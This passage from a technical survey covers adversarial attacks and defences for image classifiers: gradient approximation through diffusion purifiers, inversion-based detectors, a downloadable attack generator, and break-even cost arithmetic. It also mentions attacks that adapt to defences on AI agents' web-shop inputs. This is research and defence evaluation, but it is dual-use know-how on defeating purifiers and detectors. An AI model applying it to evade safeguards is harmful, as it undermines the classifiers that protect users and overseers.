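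$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

If the purifier is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs, which is called expectation over transformation, or EOT.

BPDA works when the purifier changes the image only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that it is effective against blurring and JPEG compression but much less so against diffusion purifiers, which make structured changes even to clean images. These purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth the perturbation into a weaker one.

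A BPDA attack may fail only because its gradient was poor, and *Keep It Real* (2025) makes the general point that a defence isn't robust merely because its gradients are hard to compute. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification because of poor gradients. Researchers now use gradient checkpointing to compute exact gradients through the whole purifier, and PGD with EOT has proved a stronger test than AutoAttack. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also describes purification as particularly susceptible to attackers with accurate gradients.

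Simple transformations perform worst as defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents on 60 web-shop pages. When the attacker learned which defence was in use, accuracy under attack fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

An instance-specific attack can adapt to a new defence immediately because it computes new gradients for each image. Diff-PGD adapts to a purifier this way, while query attacks adapt using the victim model's outputs. A trained generator can't adapt until its owner retrains it with the defence included, but after that it needs no extra computation per image. It would be useful to know how well a generator trained through a purifier works, because computing the gradients is the main difficulty in adaptive attacks, and the generator would need them only during training.

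### Detection by inversion

A defender can also try to detect adversarial images and reject them. Lorenz and colleagues invert each image with a deterministic diffusion sampler, regenerate it, and train a ResNet-50 to tell regenerated adversarial images from regenerated clean ones. They expected adversarial images to leave a recognisable trace because such images lie outside the distribution the diffusion model has learned.

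The detector did well on attacks it had seen in training, with an accuracy of 93.2% for PGD with a budget of only 1/255 and 99.9% for DiffAttack. In the DiffAttack test, it caught every adversarial image and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images.

The detector may have recognised DiffAttack's images by their processing rather than by the attack, since all of them had passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. The images were also smaller than the detector's diffusion model required, so Lorenz and colleagues padded them with zeros, which made them easier to detect unless the clean images had the same padding. Testing the detector on photographs that Stable Diffusion had inverted and regenerated without an attack would show whether it responds to the processing alone.

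Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% is high if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million images were adversarial, the detector would catch all 100 but also flag about 2,000 clean images. For weak PGD attacks the false-alarm rate was 8.7%, so it would flag about 87,000 clean images.

More seriously, detection transferred very poorly to attacks missing from the training data. Lorenz and colleagues describe their detector as a complement to other defences because an attacker can adapt to it, but it can't adapt in response. Such an attacker may be able to defeat it. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images that use the same principle of inversion and reconstruction, and their accuracy fell to near chance. Neither adversarial training nor diffusion purification solved the problem.

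Detection also takes a lot of computation. Accuracy on the weak PGD attacks was 93.2% with 1,000 denoising steps, 80.3% with 500 and only 53.0% with 250, which is close to chance. Checking one image thus takes at least 1,000 passes through a diffusion network, while Dual-Flow needs 12 to attack one.

### What a reusable generator changes for defenders

Query limits can stop an attacker who needs hundreds of model responses per image, but not one who uses a generator and submits each image only once. Dual-Flow's weights are available to download, so an attacker can use the generator without training it, having a surrogate model or knowing how the attack works.

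Defenders can also use a published generator to make as many adversarial examples as they like, then train a detector or fine-tune the classifier on them. This should help the detector of Lorenz and colleagues, which works best on attacks like those it was trained on, until the attacker retrains the generator.

The most relevant evidence on repairing a classifier concerns universal perturbations. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that these perturbations make a few features dominate a network's deeper layers. They measured this by rescaling a layer's activations into probabilities $p_k$ and computing the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Four equally active neurons have an entropy of 1.39, which falls to 0.17 if one has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

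Their defence alters clean images to lower this entropy, then fine-tunes the network to label the altered images correctly. It uses at most 5% of the training data and no examples of the attack. It cut the average targeted success rate across seven networks from 79.4% to 2.8%, taking about 19 minutes per network, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points.

Sun and colleagues defended against fixed patterns, so their defence may not work against generators that adapt to each image. It might work against Dual-Flow, whose perturbations also add strong features of the target class. But an attacker who obtained the repaired network could fit a new pattern or generator to it.

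Generators are useful for robustness testing because they can produce many test images quickly. A developer could run the same generator on every new version of a classifier to check for regressions. A high success rate reveals a real weakness, but a low rate is only weak evidence of robustness, since a per-image search using the classifier's own gradients might still succeed. Djilani and colleagues found that networks built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resist transfer and query attacks, which is a good reason to keep AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as the main test.

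A frozen generator is a poor substitute for PGD in adversarial training because the classifier could learn to ignore that generator's patterns and remain vulnerable to others. Blau and colleagues point out that even ordinary adversarial training generalises poorly to unfamiliar kinds of attack. The trainer would have to keep updating the generator as the classifier changed, which would use up much of the computation saved.

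### When training pays for itself

A generator saves computation once the number of attacked images exceeds the computation used for training divided by the computation saved per image. Dual-Flow provides a rough example, measured in forward passes through the denoising network. It trains for 50,000 steps with a batch size of 8, so it processes 400,000 training images. Each image needs six outward passes without gradients and six return steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, training takes the equivalent of 6 + 6 × 3 = 24 forward passes per image. Attacking an image with the trained model takes 12.

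For the per-image alternative, assume 450 units. This corresponds to an attack like DiffAttack, with 30 updates through 5 denoising steps, forwards and backwards: 30 × 5 × 3. The break-even point is then

$$\frac{400{,}000 \times 24}{450 - 12} \approx 22{,}000 \text{ images}$$

The figure of 450 is assumed from the attack's design, not measured, and it leaves out the classifier, the autoencoder and the initial inversion. If classifier-free guidance doubles the number of passes, the break-even point falls to about 11,000 images. The break-even point rises to about 123,000 images against Diff-PGD with 10 updates through 3 denoising steps. CDMA's 50-step sampler would save slightly less per image than Dual-Flow does.

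Other per-image attacks don't use a diffusion model. In tests by DiffAttack's developers, an ordinary pixel attack with momentum took 0.2 seconds per image, while DiffAttack took 29.9 seconds, or about 0.066 seconds per pass. At that rate, Dual-Flow's 12 passes would take about 0.8 seconds, so it would never break even against the pixel attack. It could break even against a targeted attack with 300 steps. If the 0.2 seconds covers ten steps, 300 steps would take 6 seconds, and Dual-Flow would break even after about 120,000 images.

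Total computation matters less to an attacker who can train in advance but has to alter each image quickly. A video camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. GAP's feed-forward generator, which took 0.28 milliseconds per image, could easily keep up, but Dual-Flow probably could not.

The comparison also depends on the number of target classes. Dual-Flow's main training run covers eight classes. Specialising the model for one class takes another 10,000 steps with a batch size of 4, or about 960,000 units, but improves transfer by less than three percentage points. This extra training uses fewer units overall than the 450-unit attack only after roughly 2,200 images of that class.
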